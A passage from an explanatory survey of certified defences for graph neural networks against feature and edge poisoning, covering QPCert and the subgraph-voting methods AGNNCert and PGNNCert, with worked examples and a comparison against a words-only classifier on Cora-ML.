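where $m$ is the number of labelled nodes, $y_i=\pm1$ is the label of node $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight that training determines. The number $Q_{ti}$, an entry of the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a training step on node $i$ affects the network's output at node $t$.

QPCert first computes a range for every kernel entry, given how much the attacker may change the data. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so optimality conditions describe its solution exactly and can replace the inner training step of the two-level poisoning problem. A standard solver then looks for the kernel entries and weights that push the node's score furthest towards the opposite sign. If the score still keeps its sign, the node is certified.

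For example, suppose each class has one labelled node, both weights are 1, and the kernel entries lie between 0.7 and 0.9 for the right class and between 0.4 and 0.6 for the wrong one. The worst score is $0.7-0.6=0.1$, which is still positive. The full problem is hard because the weights change too. The solver needs two yes-or-no variables per labelled node, so the method suits graphs with few labels. The two-class version of Cora-ML in these experiments had 20 labelled nodes.

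QPCert covers changes to node features, each within a set distance of the original, and assumes that the edges are correct, so its guarantee does not apply to the edge attacks that RGCN and Pro-GNN were built to resist. Extending it to edges would require new ranges for the kernel entries, whose formula uses the adjacency matrix in several places. The guarantee is exact only at infinite width and holds with high probability for a wide finite network. It covers GCNs and several other standard architectures, but not robust aggregation or learned graphs.

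Within these limits, all the GNNs had higher certified accuracy than a network without a graph, even when the attacker could alter the features of every labelled node. GIN and GraphSAGE, which in these experiments add up the values of each node's neighbours, had the lowest certified accuracies among the GNNs. In artificial graphs, more edges improved a GCN's certified accuracy against small changes but lowered it against large ones.

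### Splitting the edges and voting

Two methods from 2025 do cover changed edges, and they work with any kind of GNN. Both assign each edge to only one of $S$ subgraphs, using a fixed hash function of the index numbers of its two nodes. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes and features. A classifier labels the target node in each subgraph, and the most common label is the final prediction.

A changed edge can affect only one subgraph, so at worst it moves one vote from the leading class to the runner-up. If the leading class has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up $n_b$, the prediction is safe against

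$$P=\Big\lfloor\frac{n_a-n_b-t}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

changed edges, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 50 subgraphs and a vote of 40 to 6, the certificate covers 16 or 17 edges. The proof involves no random sampling, so it holds with certainty.

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) splits the graph only at prediction time, which gives a certificate against evasion. It reports about 70% certified accuracy for node classification when the attacker changes 200 edges.

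*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to poisoning. Its method, PGNNCert, trains a separate classifier on each subgraph, so a changed edge corrupts at most one classifier. Training must be repeatable, with fixed random seeds, so that an unchanged subgraph always produces the same classifier. With 50 subgraphs, the certificate covers up to 25 changed edges, a maximum reached when the vote is unanimous, and requires 50 training runs instead of thousands.

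A second version of PGNNCert treats each edge as two directed edges and keeps all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. An injected node then affects only one vote, however many edges it has. An ordinary changed edge can affect two votes, so by the paper's theorem a budget of 25 covers only 12 such edges, although the discussion of the results refers to 25 edges and nodes.

With 60 subgraphs, this version certified 58.8% of nodes on Cora-ML against up to 25 changes. When Li and colleagues attacked it with Metattack, 40 changes reduced its accuracy from 67.5% to 66.1%. They did not adapt Metattack to the voting, so the gap between the certified share and the accuracy under attack could mean that the certificate understates robustness, that the attack was weak, or both.

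In principle, PGNNCert could also certify Pro-GNN by running it on every subgraph, but the subgraphs would have almost no structure for Pro-GNN to learn from. Cora-ML has about 8,000 edges, so each of 50 subgraphs gets about 160. These can touch at most 320 of the 2,810 nodes, which leaves nearly nine in ten nodes in each subgraph with no neighbours. An ordinary GCN therefore has to classify most nodes from their words alone. AGNNCert needs even smaller subgraphs, because certifying a prediction against 200 changed edges takes a lead of at least 400 votes, and so at least 400 subgraphs.

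The large certified budgets look less impressive when compared with a words-only classifier. Edge changes cannot affect such a classifier, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every budget. Hou and colleagues measured this accuracy at 65.0% on Cora-ML, with a different split of the data. That is higher than PGNNCert's 58.8% at a budget of 25 and only slightly lower than its 68% on the clean graph. Li and colleagues compared PGNNCert with other certified defences, but a words-only classifier would have been harder to beat.
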